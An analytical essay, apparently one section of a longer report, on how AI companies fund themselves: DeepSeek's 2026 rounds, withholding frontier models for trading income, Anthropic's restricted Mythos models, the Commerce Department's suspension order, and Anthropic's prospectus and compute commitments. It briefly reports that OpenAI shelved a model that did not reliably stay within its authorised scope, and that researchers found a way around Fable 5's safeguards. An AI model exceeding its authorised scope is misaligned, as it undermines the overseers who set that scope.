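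DeepSeek closed its first funding round in June 2026, raising about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang contributed about 20 billion, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The target had been at least 10 billion yuan when talks for that round began in July.

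In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million, or about 100 million a month. At that rate, the two rounds would cover its losses for more than a century. DeepSeek needed the money to build data centres, and their construction cost is recorded as an expense only gradually, as the equipment wears out. Trading profits were enough to pay for a strong research laboratory but not for the infrastructure it wanted next.

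Liang gave up very little control in return. Most first-round investors had to put their money into a partnership that he managed, where they had no votes and could not sell for five years. The exception was the Chinese government's AI investment fund, which invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and was free to sell. The second round also raised money without giving investors votes. According to the Chinese-language newspaper report *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* (世界新聞網), investors had almost no room to negotiate and received only limited information. Liang still holds more than 75% of the company.

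A secretive company could hope for similar terms, but its investors would need more private information. DeepSeek's investors could download its models, test them and compare them with others.

The state's share has grown as well. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* reports that state capital supplied 27% of the second round, technology companies 41.9% and venture funds 26.5%. New partners in the investment vehicle include China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. These shareholders have no votes, but the Chinese government can still pressure a company that relies on Chinese land, electricity and chips. State investment also gives officials a reason to follow the company's progress and help it.

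DeepSeek is still short of chips despite its new funding. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT processors for the new data centre, but Huawei can supply only about 16,000 at first and has raised its prices. US export controls keep the most advanced American chips out of reach. Within about a year, DeepSeek will have gone from relying on one man's trading fund to taking money from dozens of shareholders. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) cites a person familiar with the plan who confirms that the company is also preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. A listing would oblige it to publish accounts and describe its business risks.

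### The argument for keeping the best model in-house

SSI and the early DeepSeek both spent money they had not earned from their AI. A company could also make money by using its best model itself instead of selling access to it. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, expects AI companies to move in this direction because their other options look poor. He thinks they cannot easily cut research spending without falling behind, or raise prices, since customers can switch and makers of open models can distil the best systems and catch up in 6 to 12 months. He estimates that investors will fund losses for only about one more round. OpenAI or Anthropic might raise $250–500 billion at a valuation of up to $2.5 trillion, but probably not $1 trillion at a valuation of $4 trillion.

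Some evidence supports the last point. In a contents line of *AI #193*, a newsletter from November 2026, thezvi writes that OpenAI is struggling to raise funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. DeepSeek's second funding round, however, grew to ten times its original target that autumn. Investors may be reaching their limit with the largest companies while still having plenty of money for smaller ones.

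Abramovitch's main example is trading. He argues that the total value of an advantage in trading is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm alone could earn V from an advantage, then n firms that share it earn

V / n in total, or V / n² each.

Two firms would earn a quarter of V each, and five would earn 4% of V each, because traders with the same information compete for the same opportunities. If only one firm has a model that can predict from a company report that the share price will rise, that firm can buy a large amount before the price moves, but if five firms have the model, their orders push the price up almost at once.

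If an AI company sold the model to five trading firms, it would collect only V / 5 even if it charged them everything they earned with it, whereas it could earn V by trading alone. The formula is a rule of thumb for which Abramovitch offers no data, and real advantages may lose value faster or slower. It is plausible that sharing a model reduces the total earned from trading, but a similar loss is much less plausible for most other uses of AI. A model that helps one hospital write its records is just as useful to that hospital when a thousand others have it, so a company loses a great deal by not selling it for such uses.

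The formula also makes the argument depend on the company's lead. If open models catch up in 6 to 12 months, n then rises again and the advantage shrinks, even if the company never sold anything. To keep earning V, the company would need a better model at least once a year.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter article from July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about software. If one or two companies are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high mark-up. If several companies have equally good models, the models become cheap and the profits go to whoever builds the best products with them. The case for a company to withhold its best model is strongest between these extremes, when it has a narrow lead and can use the model to build software that competitors cannot match with older ones. The article says OpenAI and Anthropic are in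 this position, but that there may soon be five to seven companies at the top.

Here the company has a business reason to withhold its model, because its lead is too small to command a high price for long, whereas the usual picture is of a company that hides its AI because it is far ahead. A company with such a small lead is not close to outgrowing its state.

Both arguments tend to understate how much a company needs besides a good model. Trading firms have capital, fast connections to exchanges and experience in managing risk, and drug companies know how to run clinical trials. An AI company can buy or hire some of this. Abramovitch notes that many employees of AI companies previously worked at trading firms, that AI laboratories already work with such firms, and that Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs. He also mentions an unconfirmed rumour that SSI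 trades with its own models.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, rejected hoarding the best models in July 2026. He said he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands and that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". His statement is not binding, but it fits OpenAI's present interests. As Big Technology observes, withholding the best models would probably lose companies much of their income from selling access to them, just when the leading companies want to list their shares. Anthropic limited this loss for part of 2026 by continuing to sell its next best model.

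### How much compute discreet income could buy

Abramovitch estimates that the trading industry earns about $200 billion a year in net trading revenue and that some firms earn as much as $50 billion. Both figures are rough, because he cites no company accounts for them. They also overstate what firms could spend on AI, because net trading revenue is what a firm makes on its trades before paying staff, most other costs and taxes.

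gentic.news quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs up to $50 billion. This figure is also approximate and comes from a seller of the equipment, but it can be used to compare the different sources of money.

| Source of money | Amount | Gigawatts at $50 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| SSI, all funding so far | about $8 billion | 0.16 |
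| DeepSeek, both rounds in 2026 | about $23 billion | 0.46 |
| Anthropic, round of May 2026 | $65 billion | 1.3 |
| OpenAI, round of March 2026 | $122 billion | 2.4 |
| One of the largest trading firms, one year | up to $50 billion | 1 |
| Whole trading industry, one year | about $200 billion | 4 |

In September 2025 NVIDIA and OpenAI announced a plan for 10 gigawatts, in which NVIDIA intended to invest up to $100 billion. The companies have since reportedly cut the deal back substantially, but it indicates the scale a leading company was aiming for. At Huang's price, 10 gigawatts would cost up to $500 billion. That is ten years of revenue for a firm earning $50 billion a year, or two and a half years of revenue for the entire industry.

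A company can spread the cost over several years. If the equipment lasted five years, 10 gigawatts would cost about $100 billion a year, plus electricity. An AI company would need half the trading industry's revenue to cover that. With a tenth of the industry's revenue, or $20 billion, it could sustain 2 gigawatts before any other expenses. If Abramovitch's figures are double the true amounts, it could sustain only one. The company would still be a large laboratory, bigger than anything SSI can afford, but well behind a competitor that can also draw on customers and investors.

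An AI far better than today's trading systems might earn more than the industry does now. It could make long-term investments as well as quick trades, or predict which firms would gain from AI itself. All of this takes capital. A company that began with $8 billion and doubled it every year would have $50 billion after about 2.6 years, but only if it spent none of the money on chips. Larger orders also move prices against the buyer, so high returns become harder to sustain as the fund grows.

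Better algorithms could lower the costs instead. A company that learned to do the same work with a tenth of the compute would need a tenth of the money. This would help most during a software intelligence explosion and less afterwards, when Davidson's company has to buy chips and then physical capital.

### Who would notice the income

A company can earn only so much from trading without attracting attention. As long as its profits resemble those of a good ordinary fund, outsiders have no particular reason to suspect that it has an exceptional model. If a newcomer earned more than the largest established firm within two years, competitors would try to find out why, starting by offering jobs to its staff. Other traders might also refuse to deal with a firm that nearly always wins, or offer it worse prices.

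Regulators can already see much of this activity. Exchanges and brokers keep records of trades, and in the United States, investment managers with more than $100 million in listed shares must report their holdings every quarter. Those reports would not reveal a model or show trades that the company opened and closed between reporting dates. But authorities that police market manipulation can demand an explanation for unusual trading, and they would have a political reason to do so if a firm took large sums from pension funds and banks. The company would also be legally required to report its profits to tax authorities, though it could keep its model secret from the state for some time.

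Drug discovery brings in money more slowly and exposes the company in other ways. A developer must test a new drug on people, which usually takes years, and submit the results to a regulator before selling it. Patent applications normally become public long before the drug earns anything. The company could get cash sooner by selling promising molecules early to an established drug maker, but the buyer would examine them carefully. One good molecule would reveal little about the AI that found it, but a small company offering dozens of them, for unrelated diseases, would make buyers and competitors curious.

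Software products could bring in more than trading, since companies in every industry buy software, but they are also the source of income most likely to reveal a withheld model. Customers can see what a product does, and competitors can buy it, study it and sometimes distil the model behind it. If an AI company used a withheld model to compete with its own business customers, they would have a reason to switch suppliers, and they could complain to antitrust authorities that the company was competing against them with a tool it refused to sell them. The authorities could then demand internal documents about the model, even if no one in government had been looking for a secret AI.

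## Anthropic's withheld models in 2026

Anthropic had to weigh the income from its best model against the benefits of withholding it, unlike Safe Superintelligence, which had nothing to sell, and DeepSeek, which gave its models away. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was earning more than $2 billion a month from its Claude models when it announced one that it considered too dangerous for general sale. It withheld that model for about two months and then released a restricted successor, which a government order forced it to switch off for 18 days. Its revenue over this period gives some indication of whether sales of weaker models can pay for a stronger one that a company withholds.

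### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason. The main worry was computer security. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, and an attacker with the model could find them too.

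Anthropic therefore offered the model only to organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30 when it appeared in June, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits, enough for 800 billion tokens of output, so the programme may have brought in little cash at first.

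Anthropic withheld access to Claude Mythos Preview but was open about its capability. It published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling commercially, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company wrote that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy models of that class safely and at scale.

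On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that, in Anthropic's view, made it fit for general sale. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange and blocked those that looked like attempts to attack software. This let the company sell most of the model's abilities and withhold only the most dangerous ones.

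This compromise had drawbacks. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and it began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to study jailbreaks (attempts to bypass the safeguards). Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". It also says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present.

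### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before sending either family of models abroad or giving any foreigner access to them, even inside the United States. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

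Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. The department had often sent them to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

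The controls applied only to two families of models, and only to people who were neither American nor lawful residents of the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. According to Evans (2026), it included around 100 American companies and government agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos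 5 remained available only to the approved organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed whom to add.

Accounts of the reason for the order differ. Anthropic attributes it to Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview with a former White House adviser on AI, adds that the official explanation shifted before settling on Anthropic's plan to give access to SK Telecom,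 a South Korean company.

Some observers suspected a political motive because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. That summer the two were still in court over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk in February, which came after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

The legal theory behind the order was also weak in places. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 gets an answer but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and that a 2016 rule excludes merely potential access. Mayer Brown adds that under three of the department's own advisory opinions, remote access to software is not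 an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

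None of these objections prevented the suspension. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler confirmed the department had carried out no interagency review and said this kind of letter did not require one. A government may therefore need only one cabinet secretary and a doubtful reading of the law to stop a company selling a model, at least for a few weeks. Acting this way is much faster than the half-year response considered for Davidson's industrial scenario. However, officials had been hearing about Mythos for two months, and it was a public product that someone else had tested for them.

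OpenAI complied with a government request without being sent a letter, and first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But Kessler told Congress that companies that did not follow the scheme now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

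### Revenue while the best model was off general sale

Anthropic reported a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of over $30 billion in early April and over $47 billion in May, so its monthly revenue had grown from about $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion. The public could not buy Mythos Preview during that period. Around 50 organisations were using it, partly on free credits, and they could hardly have added over $1 billion a month, so almost all the growth must have come from weaker models such as Claude Opus.

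Anthropic's later prospectus shows that the May revenue figure was not a brief peak. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter, equivalent to $46 billion a year, and $16.96 billion for the third. It gives $33.24 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $4.72 billion for the first quarter. The growth rates in the table come from Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026).

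| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Access to the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Withheld from April, except for three days of Fable 5 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | Fable 5 on general sale, Mythos 5 restricted |

A company can evidently withhold its best model for a few months and still grow very quickly on income from its other models. Secrecy therefore conflicts less with total revenue than with revenue from the best model. But these figures don't show whether withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic money, because nobody knows how much it would have earned by selling the model in April.

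Other factors also raised revenue. It had already grown twelvefold in 2025, and Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* attributes part of the growth to demand for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Publicity about Mythos may have attracted customers to the models they could buy. Anthropic's staff could also use Mythos to improve the company's other products, and if they did, the withheld model contributed to the revenue that funded it.

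The test was also short, and Anthropic's lead was small. Less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model that the government wanted to restrict in the same way. A company trying to outgrow its state would have to withhold its best model for much longer, while rivals kept releasing better products. Anthropic's weaker models sold well in the spring because they could compete with rivals' models, and those sales would not have lasted if Anthropic had stopped improving them.

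Growth slowed in the third quarter, while Fable 5 was on sale throughout. Selling the best model need not have caused the slowdown, since there are several other possible explanations. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, which gives slightly lower preliminary figures, mentions competition from OpenAI and cheaper Chinese models, price cuts, and two large customers, Meta and Microsoft, that had begun to rely more on their own tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds that users disliked several of the Opus models, that the new data retention rule put some customers off Fable, and that demand may be lower in summer. He also mentions how impressive OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was, but it came out in September, so it could have affected only the last few weeks of the quarter.

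Anthropic also gave up some revenue deliberately, but this can explain only a small part of the slowdown. It told investors that distillation had accounted for 5–7% of its revenue and that it had cut this back materially in the third quarter. If that share applied to the second quarter, distillation brought in $580–810 million. Even if Anthropic had lost all of that in the third quarter, its other revenue would have grown by 54–58%, still far below 144%.

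### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, argued in an essay on 26 June that restricted access would ruin the economics of AI companies. The government was then holding back both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball says that a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train and that the developer recovers a significant fraction of this in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay uses up part of that period. He adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies" the government approves. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which shared Anthropic's interest in wider release, although he had kept the right to publish his own views.

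The 18-day suspension gives a rough idea of how much revenue a delay might cost. If a model earns most of its money in its first three months, 18 days is a fifth of that time. If it takes six months, 18 days is a tenth. Anthropic kept some of the business because customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. It also recovered some of the lost time, because Fable 5's lead would last until rivals released something stronger, and the government was delaying OpenAI too. Chinese developers faced no such delay. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that use of open Chinese models had surged in the preceding weeks, though it attributes this to customers trying to save money.

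Anthropic's second-quarter revenue is consistent with Ball's view, because it came from models that were only months old. He would predict trouble if a company kept selling the same models while it held back their successors, and Anthropic never did this for long. The third quarter offers him some support, since growth fell when, in Mowshowitz's judgement, customers found Anthropic's models less useful compared with its rivals'. Mowshowitz expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter because he considers the newer Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available.

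Ball's remark about data centres is easier to check. Suppose a $100 billion data centre has to pay for itself in five years. It would need to bring in $20 billion a year, or $200 million from each of 100 customers, before covering electricity and staff. In the 12 months to September, only about 250 of Anthropic's customers spent at least $10 million. A few may have spent far more, but 100 organisations chosen to defend critical software would probably not include all the biggest spenders. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, well above the $100 billion in this example.

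A company can fill its data centres by serving an older model to millions of people, while giving its best model to only 100 approved customers, or to nobody. Ball's argument limits how long this can last, because the older model has to stay ahead of what others offer cheaply. If open models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, as Abramovitch estimates, the company must put a better model on sale at least that often. It can always keep one model in reserve, but that model cannot get far ahead of the ones it sells unless its rivals also fall behind.

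A company that withholds a model from customers can still use some of what it spent on it. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI kept the base model, the network before later training shapes its behaviour, and could train it further for another product. The company lost time and the sales of one version, but probably only a small part of its investment. Unlike OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic trusted Mythos Preview enough to let partners use it.

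### Copying through distillation

Ball's argument gives companies a reason to sell early and widely, but doing so exposes them to distillation, since any customer could in principle use a model's answers to train a competing one.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Both companies were making allegations about competitors, based on records that outsiders cannot inspect, but Anthropic's statement to investors is consistent with them. If distillation brought in 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue, the company was earning a substantial amount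 from being copied.

Anthropic's decision to cut back sales for distillation shows the conflict between secrecy and revenue within a single company. Each sale brought in money immediately but helped a possible competitor later. Anthropic might prefer to do without such customers while it was short of computing capacity or confident of its lead, but a company that needed cash would find this harder.

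Restricting Mythos Preview to about 50 named organisations made distillation much harder, since nobody could sign up under a false name and any partner found copying the model would lose access. But the protection was temporary. If competitors take a fixed time to copy a model once they have access, withholding it for nine weeks delays them by at most nine weeks. The delay may be shorter, because they also make progress of their own in the meantime.

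How far the open models lag depends on what is measured. In the interview, Ball agrees that they will do well in the long run but go through a period of "distinct lag", with their economics getting worse. Axios, however, mentions two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Anthropic's repeat of the Amazon test partly supports this, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit. But the test involved only a few simple flaws, and Fable's safeguards were meant to block its more advanced abilities, so the result is little evidence of how Kimi would compare with Mythos 5.

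Distillation might also have helped the government defend its order. A *Harvard Law Review* essay predicts that the Commerce Department would have argued that giving someone access to a model releases its technology, because a user can distil it. The essay finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a runnable program as a release, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Still, Anthropic and the government both had reasons to keep a strong model away from foreign competitors. A company that accepts the government's help with this lets officials choose its customers, as Lutnick did with his annex.

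### Whether Anthropic could have hidden Mythos

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Anthropic conceded the main premise of the case for state control when it announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. By this argument, if some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch, a government can reasonably ask why a private company should decide who gets them.

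The order of events supports a weaker version of this, in which the announcement drew the government's attention but the release led it to intervene. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government in the ten weeks before 30 June, while officials prepared the June executive order, so this work began within weeks of the announcement. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But the government issued no order against Mythos Preview while only selected partners had it. It acted after Fable 5 went on general sale and Amazon reported a way around its safeguards.

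If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos, its other models would have brought in much the same revenue, at least for a few months. It would have lost the Glasswing income, which was probably small, and some free publicity. Raising money might have been harder. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, from investors who knew that it had Mythos. Without the announcement, it would have had to tell some of them privately or accept a valuation based on its weaker models. It also had thousands of employees, compared with Safe Superintelligence's 50 or so, and some of them would have known about the model and been free to leave. Software makers would not have learned about the flaws Mythos had found unless Anthropic reported them and explained how it had found so many.

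No federal law required Anthropic to disclose the model. The executive order's scheme is voluntary and covers models that a developer intends to release. Ball has pointed out that developers will increasingly make the most consequential decisions, about internal use and AI systems that improve themselves, before any release, so rules that apply only on release will not cover those decisions.

California's SB 53 goes further. Since January 2026, it has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also protects employees who report such risks. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could not lawfully have told California that it saw no such risk in a model if its own tests had found one. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties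 from January 2027.

The California summaries are confidential, however, so rivals and the public would still not have heard of Mythos. The duty also concerns risk rather than ability. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident might do, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An honest assessment would probably include a model's extraordinary hacking skills, but it might barely cover extraordinary skill at trading shares or designing better AI, even though that could do more to help a company outgrow its state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

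The most likely form of concealment under these rules is a model that some officials know about but the public does not. Intelligence agencies will do most of the testing under the executive order, using classified standards, and Ball fears that they will examine models nobody outside has heard of. A company with such a model could keep its lead secret from rivals, but it would depend on the goodwill of the officials who knew.

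It would also have few allies if that goodwill ran out, because nobody outside the company would miss a model they had never heard of. When the government shut down Fable 5, a customer went to court, members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation, and investors and executives complained in public. They objected because they or the people they represented had been using the model or expected to profit from it. Ball thinks AI companies' best political protection against the state is to sell so widely that every bank, university and industry has a stake in them.

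## Anthropic's prospectus and stock market listing

Selling to every bank and university, as Ball recommends, takes an enormous amount of compute, which Anthropic rents from other companies. It published the rental terms on 26 October 2026 in its prospectus, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The prospectus and the listing give the most detailed public account so far of what a fast-growing AI company gets from investors and suppliers and what it gives them in return.

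### Money raised and money spent

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026. According to the filing, as quoted by Zvi, it still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, or about $132 billion in total. In five years, it had therefore used only about $9.4 billion of the money it had raised.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that only $2.4 billion of this cost went on serving paying customers. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and up to $640 million on free accounts. After the cost of serving paying customers, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar it earned. It needs outsiders mainly because it wants to train much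 larger models and expects to serve many more customers.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of this to convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable to their holders as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company even though no cash leaves it. The operating loss, which excludes such items, was $693 million.

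A company can expand at short notice without long commitments, but it pays more for the same chips, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. Anthropic's compute expenses rose to about $10 billion, and it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that a main cause was $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Anthropic earned about $1.70 of revenue per dollar spent on compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter.

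The listing brought in nearly as much as Anthropic had raised in its whole history. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $91.6 billion from the public offering at $83 a share, plus about $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, both before fees. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might have to issue, so it raised almost $118 billion by selling a stake of about 8%. At its last known valuation, Safe Superintelligence would have to sell a two-thirds stake to raise a little over half as much.

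### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's largest obligations are to its suppliers. Many are take-or-pay commitments, under which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's list of the contracts named in the prospectus. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs. SpaceXAI is the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents Anthropic capacity at its Colossus data centres.

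| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting in stages | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |
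| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |
| Google and other TPU providers, later capacity | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
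| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | For $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda does not secure a site in time; otherwise after a breach or missed delivery |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

Excluding the later TPU capacity, the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts total about $431 billion and are the clearest take-or-pay commitments. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that if it spends too little, "we must pay Google the difference". Amazon's contract has similar terms. Nscale, by contrast, can bill Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so Anthropic doesn't pay for data centres that are late.

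Published totals range from about $450 billion to over $900 billion. They cover different contracts, come from different drafts, and sometimes add minimum payments to maximum ones.

- About $450 billion is the Wall Street Journal's figure, quoted by Zvi, for the cloud contracts in a draft of the prospectus, spread over seven to ten years. It leaves out the Broadcom leases. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives at least $475 billion for cloud contracts in the published version. This is the sum of the SpaceXAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda contracts in the table, without the later TPU capacity.
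- $518 billion is Reuters' figure from a September draft and covers six partners. It includes Broadcom and AMD but omits Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic said that about 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.
- About $637 billion, in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), covers seven suppliers. Adding AMD and the later TPU capacity gives Tom's Hardware's total of $782–807 billion.
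- $900.9 billion is Anthropic's own total for its purchase commitments and leases, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. It comes from an amendment of 10 November, and the figure eight days earlier was $895.4 billion. Anthropic has other deals that it does not describe individually, and some payments run until 2045.

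Some of the difference also comes from how quickly Anthropic was signing contracts. Between the September draft and the October prospectus, the maximum for SpaceXAI rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and the minimum for Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to 30 September 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that more than $450 billion falls due by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. About half of the total is due in roughly the first four years, when Anthropic would most need its money for other things if AI progress were very fast.

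### The suppliers' bargaining power

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors all at once, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values Amazon's and Google's stakes at more than $100 billion each at the offer price. SpaceXAI also competes with Anthropic through its Grok models.

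Anthropic has several suppliers but relies on chips designed by Google, a competitor, for much of its future capacity. Google has its own cloud contract with Anthropic, designs the chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, and is one of the providers of the later TPU capacity. These three items make up about half of the commitments in the table.

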